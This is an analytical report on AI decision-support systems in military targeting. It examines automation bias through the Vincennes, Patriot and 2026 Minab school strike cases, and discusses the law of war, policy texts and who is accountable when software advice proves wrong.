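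The harm accumulates because the law requires commanders to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage separately for each attack. If a force strikes 100 lawful targets in a year and kills two civilians in each strike, 200 civilians die. If AI lets it strike 2,000 targets and better information halves the deaths per strike to one, the total rises to 2,000.

Shereshevsky says this is theory, not an empirical finding. Its weakest assumption is that a force will strike whatever it can find, since bombs, aircraft and crews are limited too. A force with weapons for 300 strikes may do less harm with 3,000 targets to choose from than with 300, because it can pass over the ones with families nearby. Shereshevsky also leaves open whether states that are deeply hostile to each other would destroy any less without AI. The argument is strongest for a well-supplied force whose leaders want to hit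 as much as possible, because the difficulty of finding targets was the only limit that did not depend on their goodwill, and the software removes it.

One remedy Shereshevsky and Shany explore is a stricter rule for AI-assisted strikes, under which civilian deaths above a fixed number would make a strike presumptively illegal. Shereshevsky concedes that such a rule could encourage defenders to hide among civilians. It would also be hard to enforce while armed forces keep secret which strikes were AI-assisted.

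The case for AI starts with the errors people make without it. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on a review of thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how each kind of harm occurred. In one incident, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong location and struck civilians and friendly troops. Fairly simple software could compare the two locations and warn the pilot. A tool that searches messages for signs of families near a target could also help.

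This case is convincing about what the technology could do, but its actual effects depend on what commanders ask for. Project Maven's founders wanted mainly to save soldiers' lives and do not seem to have given much attention to civilian casualties, according to a review of Manson's book in Inside Story. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the current US administration has sought to close the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, though only Congress can remove the legal requirement for it. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* notes that shortening the search for targets from a year to a month also shortens the time in which anyone could notice a mistake. A headquarters could use the time saved to look for civilians, but so far officials have mostly publicised the number of targets.

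### What outsiders cannot observe

Outsiders cannot judge whether officers over-rely on these systems without knowing how often officers reject the software's nominations, how long they spend on each and how often the nominations are wrong. Armed forces do not routinely publish any of these figures, and any one of them alone would be misleading. For example, a twenty-second review may be long enough for a missile launcher that analysts have watched for a week but far too short for a name that nobody has looked at before.

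In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. This was the first time a US official had publicly connected AI with particular strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes in Iraq, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. He is the first known civilian to die in strikes that the United States acknowledged carrying out with AI's help, according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026). Because the official described the strikes as a group, the public cannot tell whether Maven proposed the target near al-Rawi or how long an analyst studied the images.

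Armed forces could learn some of this easily, because the software can record when an officer opens a nomination, which sources the officer reads and what the officer decides. Error rates are harder to measure, because someone has to establish afterwards who was in the building. The Intercept reported in 2020 that a study of 228 US military investigations of civilian casualties between 2002 and 2015 found that investigators inspected the site in 16 percent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in about 22 percent. Africa Command examined 37 reports of civilian casualties from 2016 to 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. A spokesman said the command lacked access to areas that al-Shabab held and could assess the claims by other methods. If those methods mean watching the drone video again, an analyst who mistook farm workers for fighters will probably repeat the mistake.

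## Investigations of mistaken strikes and shootdowns

Investigators who have radar recordings, software logs and witnesses can establish what a machine displayed and how people responded. The errors differed in three well-known cases. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread or set aside data that were largely correct. In 2003 Patriot missile crews in Iraq accepted software classifications that were wrong. In 2026 American officers approved a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that a database still listed as part of a naval base. AI's role in that decision is still disputed.

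### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, the US Navy's new system for tracking and engaging aircraft. The year before, the USS Stark had not fired back when an Iraqi aircraft hit it with two missiles in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The crew of the Vincennes labelled its radar track "unknown, assumed enemy", as they did for any aircraft leaving that airport. A petty officer checked the replies from its transponder, the device that answers a radar's request for identification. He saw a code in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use, and looked for the flight in an airline timetable. He overlooked the flight, which was running 27 minutes late.

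He then saw a code in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and the crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters. Someone announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit. Another officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers acknowledged this. The ship broadcast several warnings and received no answer. As the aircraft came closer, an officer began calling out that it was descending and speeding up. Rogers had about four minutes to decide while the gun battle continued. At 10:24 two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

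Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which compared the crew's memories with the ship's own tapes.

| | What the tapes recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 13,500 feet when hit | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III only | Mode II for a moment |

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Data from a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, matched the tapes, and the captain of the Sides had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. The inquiry attributed the crew's reports to stress, fixation on the task and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expected an attack unconsciously made the evidence fit one.

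According to the official inquiry, the crew labelled the airliner an F-14, even though the computer held the hard data. If they had believed the altitude figures on their consoles, they would have known that the aircraft was climbing away from an attack profile. Later summaries often draw nearly the opposite lesson, using the case as an example of people trusting a computer too much. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) says that the computer gave the airliner an icon that made it look like an F-14, and that the crew trusted the computer over the hard data.

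The equipment still made the mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small display. Fogarty recommended looking at ways to add this information to the large screens. The Mode II reading probably also resulted from how the equipment worked. The operator had to manually keep a listening window on the aircraft, and if he left it over the airport, the device would pick up a military aircraft on the ground.

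Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma argued in 2001 that a data problem also contributed. Aegis changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received accurate data about the wrong plane. This would explain the false reports of a descent at least as well as stress does, though nobody can now establish whether stress or the reused number caused each report.

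The inquiry's judgements about blame call for caution, because the US military was investigating itself and the published report did not disclose that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters. Admiral William Crowe, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged the ship's position in 1992. The tape data are more credible because they contradicted the Navy's own crew.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

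By contrast, the Patriot crews' software was wrong. On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its descent towards the battery matched the software's criteria. The crew requested a transponder reply and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen.

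The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew had little access to the wider air picture. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. The board also thought a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

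On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the software classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode but its launchers were on standby, so it could not fire. When an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, the system fired at once, although nobody had ordered it to shoot. This was more a failure to realise that the decision to fire had already been delegated to the system than a case of accepting bad advice.

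In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance and found that its largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. There were up to 60 Patriot units, and if each had observed every sortie, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million, which prewar testing could hardly detect, would still have produced two or three mistakes.

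### What the comparison with Aegis shows

Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita (2024) compare Patriot with Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report. Both systems can find, classify and engage a target with very little human help. The Army tended to let Patriot run automatically and taught its crews to trust it. On Aegis ships, officers set the rules for automatic action beforehand and normally keep the decision to fire with a person, reserving automatic engagement for attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They argue that an organisation's doctrine and training can raise or lower the risk of automation bias, even when the technology is similar.

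The CSET report's account of why the Patriot crews acted as they did is persuasive, and the British board's findings on training support it. The report is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach prevents mistakes, because it does not compare how many errors each service made per aircraft observed, and the two services rarely face the same mix of threats and friendly traffic. The Vincennes was also an Aegis ship, and it was firmly under human control. On 22 December 2024, about a month after the report appeared, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived.

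An officer approved the shot at the Tornado without a transponder reply or a good link to other units, so a rule requiring an officer's approval would probably not have saved the aircraft.

### The school at Minab

The building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was once part of a neighbouring base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. A fence went up between the two between 2013 and 2016. *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis from Just Security, reports that the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, and had been visible online for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly took their coordinates from that record without checking it against recent images.

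On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The next missile hit that room. Just Security counts three missiles on the compound. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted two hits on the school itself and seven detonation points across the school and the base.

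The first explanation for the apparent US strike on a school in Iran was outdated intelligence. CNN reported early on, in a story carried by KSL (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*), that the intended target was a nearby IRGC facility. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted the report the next day and rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake".

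In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor on 18 March, Albergotti (2026) argued against the suspicion that AI had chosen the school. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the base was probably on a target list that people had built over decades. Human reviewers would also have looked at each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone did.

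The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the record. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Commanders can also order vetting, an optional extra check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is not known whether anyone ordered it for Minab.

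In a CNN report of 7 July, three sources said that the platform staff use to develop targets had repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, which may be the same episode as the analyst's note. The alerts concerned the age of the intelligence, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone told the commanders the building was a school.

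Later that month, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command had held the findings of an independent military investigation since April. Nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the failures behind the strike went back years.

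Bloomberg published the fullest account in the week of 21 September, based on officials familiar with the unreleased Pentagon investigation. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the officials described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' summary of the report in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the Maven Smart System recommended the site for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in the system's recommendations. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. The Intercept (2026) had reported in July that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people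 to nine during 2025 and that officials kept the remaining staff from investigating Minab.

### Maven's part in the decision

The March and September reports conflict less than their headlines do. Albergotti's sources explained where the false label came from, and Bloomberg's described what happened to it later. People created the label and failed to correct it, and Maven then appears to have passed it on as a recommendation.

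Albergotti also called this an error AI would be unlikely to make, because software can compare images and search public information on a scale people cannot. That may be true of software that has current images and instructions to look for changes, but a program working from the old record could not detect a playground. Just Security suggested in March that such a tool would not have created the error but might have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

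The strike could easily have happened without Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Staff working by hand from the DIA's record in 2026 would also have seen the building listed as naval. Maven's most likely contribution was speed. According to Bloomberg, it cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. With those extra hours, someone might have looked at a recent image, though several slower reviews had already failed to produce a correction.

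The claim of over-reliance comes from unnamed people involved in the internal review. Even if it is right, the cause may not have been automation bias. CNN reported that senior officials knew much of the intelligence was old and decided to go ahead anyway. They also ignored alerts that software produced, so too much trust in the machine would explain only part of what happened.

There may have been an understandable reason for ignoring the alerts. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 targets carry an alert about old intelligence, and three of the 600 have become civilian buildings. An officer who follows up every alert finds nothing wrong 199 times out of 200 and will soon be tempted to dismiss them. But rechecking all 600 targets at 20 minutes each would take 200 staff hours, or one working day for 25 officers. A headquarters whose government is choosing when to start a war could probably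 find those hours, especially for buildings, which do not move.

Amnesty International has asked investigators to examine how AI may have been used at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. Such an examination would help more than a general answer about whether AI was to blame. A useful release would show when Maven first listed the school and whether an alert appeared beside the entry.

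### What remains in dispute

The US government has not directly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In July, President Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted that a conclusive report could be produced. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). By 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

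On 17 September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is compatible with the early reports that the real target was the base, because planners could have aimed at the school building believing it belonged to the base.

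The UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike on the school to a reckless failure to verify the target, according to *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026). Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The mission relied on interviews, videos, satellite images and weapon fragments, which are good evidence of what hit the school but not of what an officer in Central Command knew.

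The death toll is also unsettled. Cohen cites Iranian state media for a total of 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults. AP cites state media for 168 deaths in total, most of them children. Minab's prosecutor gave 156, and the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. The prosecutor's and the mission's figures nearly agree and are more detailed than the earlier ones, so they are probably more accurate, but AP notes that there has been no final count.

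### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg's September reporting, cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also receive more open-source information about civilian activity. Central Command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

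The military's response to a failure that officials partly blamed on over-reliance on AI includes more AI. There is a reasonable case for this, because people evidently did not finish the tedious work of comparing thousands of old records with new images, and software has a fair chance of finding a fence, a playground or a web page. Open-source information is particularly useful because it does not come from the record that was wrong.

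But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Unless a person enters the correction, the old label can return in the next list, as it did after the analyst's note in 2019. A new flag is also another alert, and CNN's sources said officials ignored the alerts they already had. A rule that blocks a strike until someone resolves the flag and signs for it would be harder to ignore, but the published accounts do not mention one.

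Nobody has published how often the new checks miss a civilian building or flag a military one by mistake.

### Where each failure lay

The three cases divide differently into mistakes at the screen, bad data, poor design and choices by the organisation.

| | Vincennes | Patriot | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by operators and approvers | Reported a climb as a descent; misread the transponder | Accepted a false classification in one case; lost track of the firing mode in the other | Used an old record without checking a recent image |
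| Bad data | Little; possibly a reused track number | False missile tracks; no reply from the Tornado's transponder | A label about ten years out of date |
| Design | No sign of climb or descent on the large screens | Classification criteria too broad for Iraq | Analysts' findings in tools with no link to the target database |
| Choices by the organisation | A gun battle close to a busy air route | Automatic operation, training to trust, poor links to other units | Ignored alerts, optional vetting, fewer civilian-harm specialists |

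These kinds of failure overlap. People chose the Patriot's criteria, for instance, and years of decisions about money and staff left MIDB in use. Distinguishing the kinds of failure is still useful because each calls for a different remedy. Training people to distrust computers might have saved the Tornado. It could have made matters worse on the Vincennes, because the computer had the correct altitude. At Minab it would have helped only if officers had then checked a source other than the old record.

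Human error appears in all three columns, so an investigator can truthfully name it as the main finding every time, but doing so does little to prevent the next mistake. For example, replacing every officer who handled the Minab target would not have removed the label from the database.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

Investigators know the outcome, and this affects how they see the evidence. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who had learned the outcome judged it more likely than those who had not, and they were largely unaware of the effect. An investigator of the Minab strike begins with one building and soon finds the sports field, but on the first day of the campaign that building was one of roughly 1,000 targets that Maven reportedly suggested. Similarly, the airliner's steady climb is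 easier to see on a printed chart than it was on a small display during a gun battle.

Allowing for hindsight does not excuse faults that people could have corrected before anyone knew the outcome. The alerts about old intelligence, the British board's objection to the broad criteria and the missing altitude trend on the Aegis screens all concern such faults. A fair investigator asks what a careful officer would have done with the same information and time. By that standard, mistakenly striking a fixed building on a decades-old list is harder to excuse than mistakenly shooting down an aircraft a few minutes away.

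Selection bias is harder to correct. Governments investigate shootdowns and bombed schools, but they seldom investigate cases in which a machine prevented a mistake. Suppose that an old target list wrongly labels eleven schools as military sites, and new software finds ten of the errors. If an air force then bombs the eleventh school, the inquiry's report will describe a strike that software recommended and omit the ten errors that the software caught. Inquiries can also miss errors that software introduces. If software added ten false targets that happened to be empty when they were bombed, nobody would investigate those strikes.

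Patriot is unusual because some of its successes are on record. Its crews engaged nine enemy missiles, all successfully by the Defense Science Board's account, and shot down two friendly aircraft. Switching off automatic operation might have saved the F/A-18 pilot, but it might also have let a missile through to a base full of soldiers. The USS Stark shows the danger of waiting too long, and someone who studied only that case would want crews to fire faster, the opposite of the lesson from the Vincennes.

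Armed forces could reduce both problems by reviewing ordinary decisions as well as disasters. Each month, a headquarters could draw 200 target files at random, some approved and some rejected, and give them to officers who do not know what happened next. These reviewers would check each file against fresh images and record whether they agreed with the original decision. If 3 of 150 approved targets turned out to be civilian buildings, the staff would estimate the error rate at 2 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to nearly 6 percent. The staff could use the rejected files to estimate how many sound targets they had turned down. For planned targets, the headquarters could run the review before the strike.

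## What law, policy and doctrine ask of commanders

Under the law of war, courts judge commanders roughly by what a competent officer would have done with the same information and time. That law applies whatever software a headquarters uses. Policies written specifically for AI are mostly weaker, since some are internal orders that a minister can change and others are political promises. None of the main ones sets a minimum accuracy for a system or a minimum time for an officer to check its output.

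### The legal duties

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. The core rules still bind both countries as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as legally required.

*Distinction* means that an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Under the Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt about a school or a house must presume it is civilian. If a system's confidence scores are accurate, six in every hundred targets with a score of 0.94 are misidentified, and no rule settles whether that is enough doubt to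 require the presumption.

*Proportionality* forbids attacking even a lawful target if the commander should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military advantage, so a commander has to weigh them for each attack.

*Feasible precautions* are the practical steps. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. As Natali Gbele explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which depends on the information, time and technical means available. Gbele also cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia,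 which held that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. (A committee wrote that report for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal, so it carries less weight than a judgment.)

The "reasonable commander" standard governs how others judge these decisions afterwards. Dorsey describes it as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time. The Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić also required the person to make reasonable use of that information.

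Suppose again that software has classed a building as an ammunition store and expects two civilian deaths, but forty people are asleep upstairs. If the commander reasonably believed the figure of two, the strike probably does not breach the proportionality rule, which concerns the harm a commander should have expected, not the harm that followed. The remaining legal question is whether the commander and staff took adequate precautions, including whether they could have found out about the people upstairs in the time they had. Most legal disputes about over-reliance would probably be about what the staff could have found out in time.

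### Does the software strain the standard?

Dorsey argues that an AI-DSS makes it harder for commanders to exercise the judgement that the standard assumes. She is mainly concerned that proportionality will become a calculation. Armed forces had already moved in this direction with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without going to a higher level. The United States and its allies used such values against Islamic State. An AI-DSS can estimate civilian deaths for far more targets than a staff could assess by hand. An officer who sees an estimate below the cut-off may then take it to mean that the strike is proportionate.

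She also expects the software to affect how commanders think. A commander may anchor on an estimate received while planners were comparing weapons, even if newer information suggests otherwise. Target lists may grow so long that staffs skip verification. Commanders who follow recommendations for months may lose the ability to weigh a case themselves. That would also weaken post-strike assessments, which later precautions depend on.

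These claims are not equally well supported. Laboratory studies support the general concern about bias, but in the Israeli experiment military personnel approved fewer strikes when software supplied the intelligence. For deskilling, Dorsey cites a study of AI-assisted design, which is very different from the work of a targeting cell. A cut-off value determines only who may approve a strike. An officer who treats "under the limit" as "proportionate" has misapplied the law, and could make the same mistake without software.

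The opposing view, which Dorsey rejects, is that an AI-DSS is a tool that provides one more source of intelligence. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check in person, and the law allows this if they assess how reliable the source is. On this view, a program is like an informant or a radar, but it has an advantage over an informant because an armed force can test it on a thousand known cases and tell its officers how often it was wrong. Refusing to use the software could breach the duty to take precautions if it would have found the families upstairs.

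This is a good argument when the commander knows the source's record and can see where its output came from. But an informant supplies one report, while an AI-DSS may supply the label, the casualty estimate and the choice of weapon, and an officer may mistake their agreement for corroboration. Also, if the supplier updates the model, last month's error rate may no longer apply.

Gbele concludes that commanders must check the reliability of the system as well as the target, and that human approval of a strike is not enough if poorly validated software shaped the information. That seems right in principle, but a commander in the field cannot test a model. The institution that buys the software has to test it and give officers an error rate for the kind of target and terrain they face, because without one they have little basis for giving the output much weight.

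### Which texts bind, and whom

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, was issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, written just after the Iran campaign. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

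Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. But its semi-autonomous category does include weapons that cue targets to an operator and prioritise them, although these do not need the senior officials' approval. A program inside a missile battery could therefore fall under the directive while a similar program on a headquarters computer does not.

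But in the Pentagon's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster adoption of AI, required contracts to permit "any lawful use" of the models, and set up a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memorandum "apparently removed" the directive's requirement for human judgment. That probably overstates its effect, since a memorandum does not normally rewrite a directive. In a June letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) still treated the directive as the department's policy. But the directive is not a statute, so the secretary could waive or rewrite it without asking Congress.

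The other texts cover more kinds of software but require less. In the table, "binding internally" means members of the organisation must comply, but outsiders generally cannot enforce the rule in court.

| Text | Legal force | Covers AI-DSS? | Who approves or decides what | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I and customary law | Binding law | Yes, like any other tool | Those who plan or decide on an attack verify the target | Forces learn the law; commanders make sure subordinates know their duties |
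| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding internally | Not stand-alone headquarters software | Senior officials approve most autonomous weapons | Operators and commanders learn what the weapon can and cannot do |
| Pentagon AI memorandum (January 2026) | Binding internally | Yes | A board can waive internal rules that slow adoption | Nothing specific to reviewing targets |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Political promise | Yes | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Users and approvers learn the system's limits and how to reduce automation bias |
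| UN draft text on autonomous weapons (2025) | Draft only | No | People keep judgement and control suited to the context | Training and other measures against automation bias |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | Binding internally | Yes | Named senior officers answer for responsible AI in each main part of the ministry | Training suited to the person's role |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Political commitment | Yes | Each ally keeps its own approvals, with clear human responsibility | No set course |
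| Australian Defence AI policy (March 2026) | Binding internally | Yes | Legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare; controls in proportion to risk | No standard for reviewing AI targets |

The Political Declaration, which began as an American initiative and has the support of more than fifty states, contains the most relevant training clause. It covers people who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it, and it names automation bias as something training should reduce. A state could meet it with an hour's lecture or with a three-week course and a test, because the clause requires only that people "sufficiently" understand the system. A measurable version might require reviewers to catch eight of ten planted errors while wrongly rejecting no more than one sound target in twenty. (These figures are invented.)

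The UN draft also mentions automation bias, but the talks behind it concern only autonomous weapons. It therefore doesn't cover officers who approve a machine's recommendations, even though they have more occasion to show that bias.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets counts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat such a program as if it does. If it does, a single review at purchase may not be enough, because the supplier will keep changing the model.

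### A commander with ninety seconds

An Australian Army essay in The Cove illustrates what these policies leave open with a scenario in which a commander has to improvise a procedure. At 2.47 a.m. the commander receives a target recommendation from an allied country's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied intelligence officers whom the commander has never met have watched the target for sixteen hours. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for legal advice. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

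Neither officer has a written procedure to consult. Australia's policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, but the military has not yet published doctrine that turns these into steps for a targeting decision. Allied policies do not provide those steps either. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", British policy "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three rest on the same law of war and, by using the word "appropriate", leave others to set the procedure. According to the essay, Australians serving with allies in practice work to whatever standard the ally has built into the tool.

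The essay's main proposal is a published matrix with five phases of targeting, three tempos (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for the AI, from decision support to recommendation with execution. Each of the 45 combinations would have its own procedure, but the essay leaves all the cells empty. It also proposes five draft procedures for units to try, teaching on AI-derived targets in officer education, and a new legal review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces a model.

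The criticism is fair, but it doesn't mean the commander has no legal standard. If the staff cannot verify the target in ninety seconds and waiting would do no serious harm, the commander should refuse, and the essay ends by reminding readers that they can say no. If the target is a launcher about to fire on a city, a ninety-second check may be all that is feasible. Doctrine could also specify what the check must include at a minimum, for instance one source that did not come from the model and, for a building, an image less than a week old. An officer could apply such a rule at 2.47 a.m., and an investigator could later establish whether the officer did.

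The headquarters may also be partly responsible for the short deadline. Staff had been watching the target for sixteen hours, long enough for an Australian officer to look at the evidence before the recommendation arrived. If a force chooses to shorten the time for verification, its claim that a proper check was not feasible is weak, because accepting that claim would let it reduce its legal duties by working faster. The claim is stronger when the enemy forces it to act quickly.

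### Who answers when the advice is wrong

If a strike on the wrongly labelled building kills forty people, the state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual was at fault, and it may owe compensation. That compensation is hard to collect, because few courts have jurisdiction over a foreign state's conduct in war.

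A commander's criminal liability depends on what the commander knew. An honest mistake is generally not a war crime, even if careless. In the Galić case, the tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians but excluded mere negligence. States and courts still disagree about recklessness. The UN mission's findings on the Minab school strike relied on a reckless failure to verify. An officer who approves a strike after dismissing a warning that the intelligence is ten years old therefore faces more legal risk than one who never saw a warning. This gives officers a slight incentive not to learn about a system's faults. Compulsory training weakens that incentive, because a commander who has taken the course cannot easily plead ignorance.

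Military discipline covers more conduct than criminal law. After an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime because it judged the strike unintentional. US military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which could cover an officer who approves targets without opening the files. That rule would be harder to apply fairly if the officer's superiors had allowed twenty seconds for each target.

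In that case the superiors may also be held responsible. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, commanders must prevent and repress breaches by people under their control, and they are responsible if they had information that should have warned them and did nothing feasible about it. The Cove's essay applies these articles to AI-assisted strikes. They fit a commander who knows that analysts are skipping checks, but they fit less well when everyone followed the procedure and the software was wrong, because a program is not a subordinate who can commit a breach.

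The operator who confirmed the label can face the same charges as the commander, in proportion to what the operator knew and could do. An analyst who saw washing on the roof and didn't report it is much more culpable than one who saw only a single blurred image.

Developers are the hardest to hold liable. A prosecutor would usually have to show that they knowingly helped with a crime, and their contracts and the secrecy of military software make civil claims difficult. The aftermath of the Vincennes shootdown shows that sometimes no one is held legally responsible. The US Navy did not discipline the captain. Families of some of the passengers sued the government and companies involved in building Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims without accepting legal liability.

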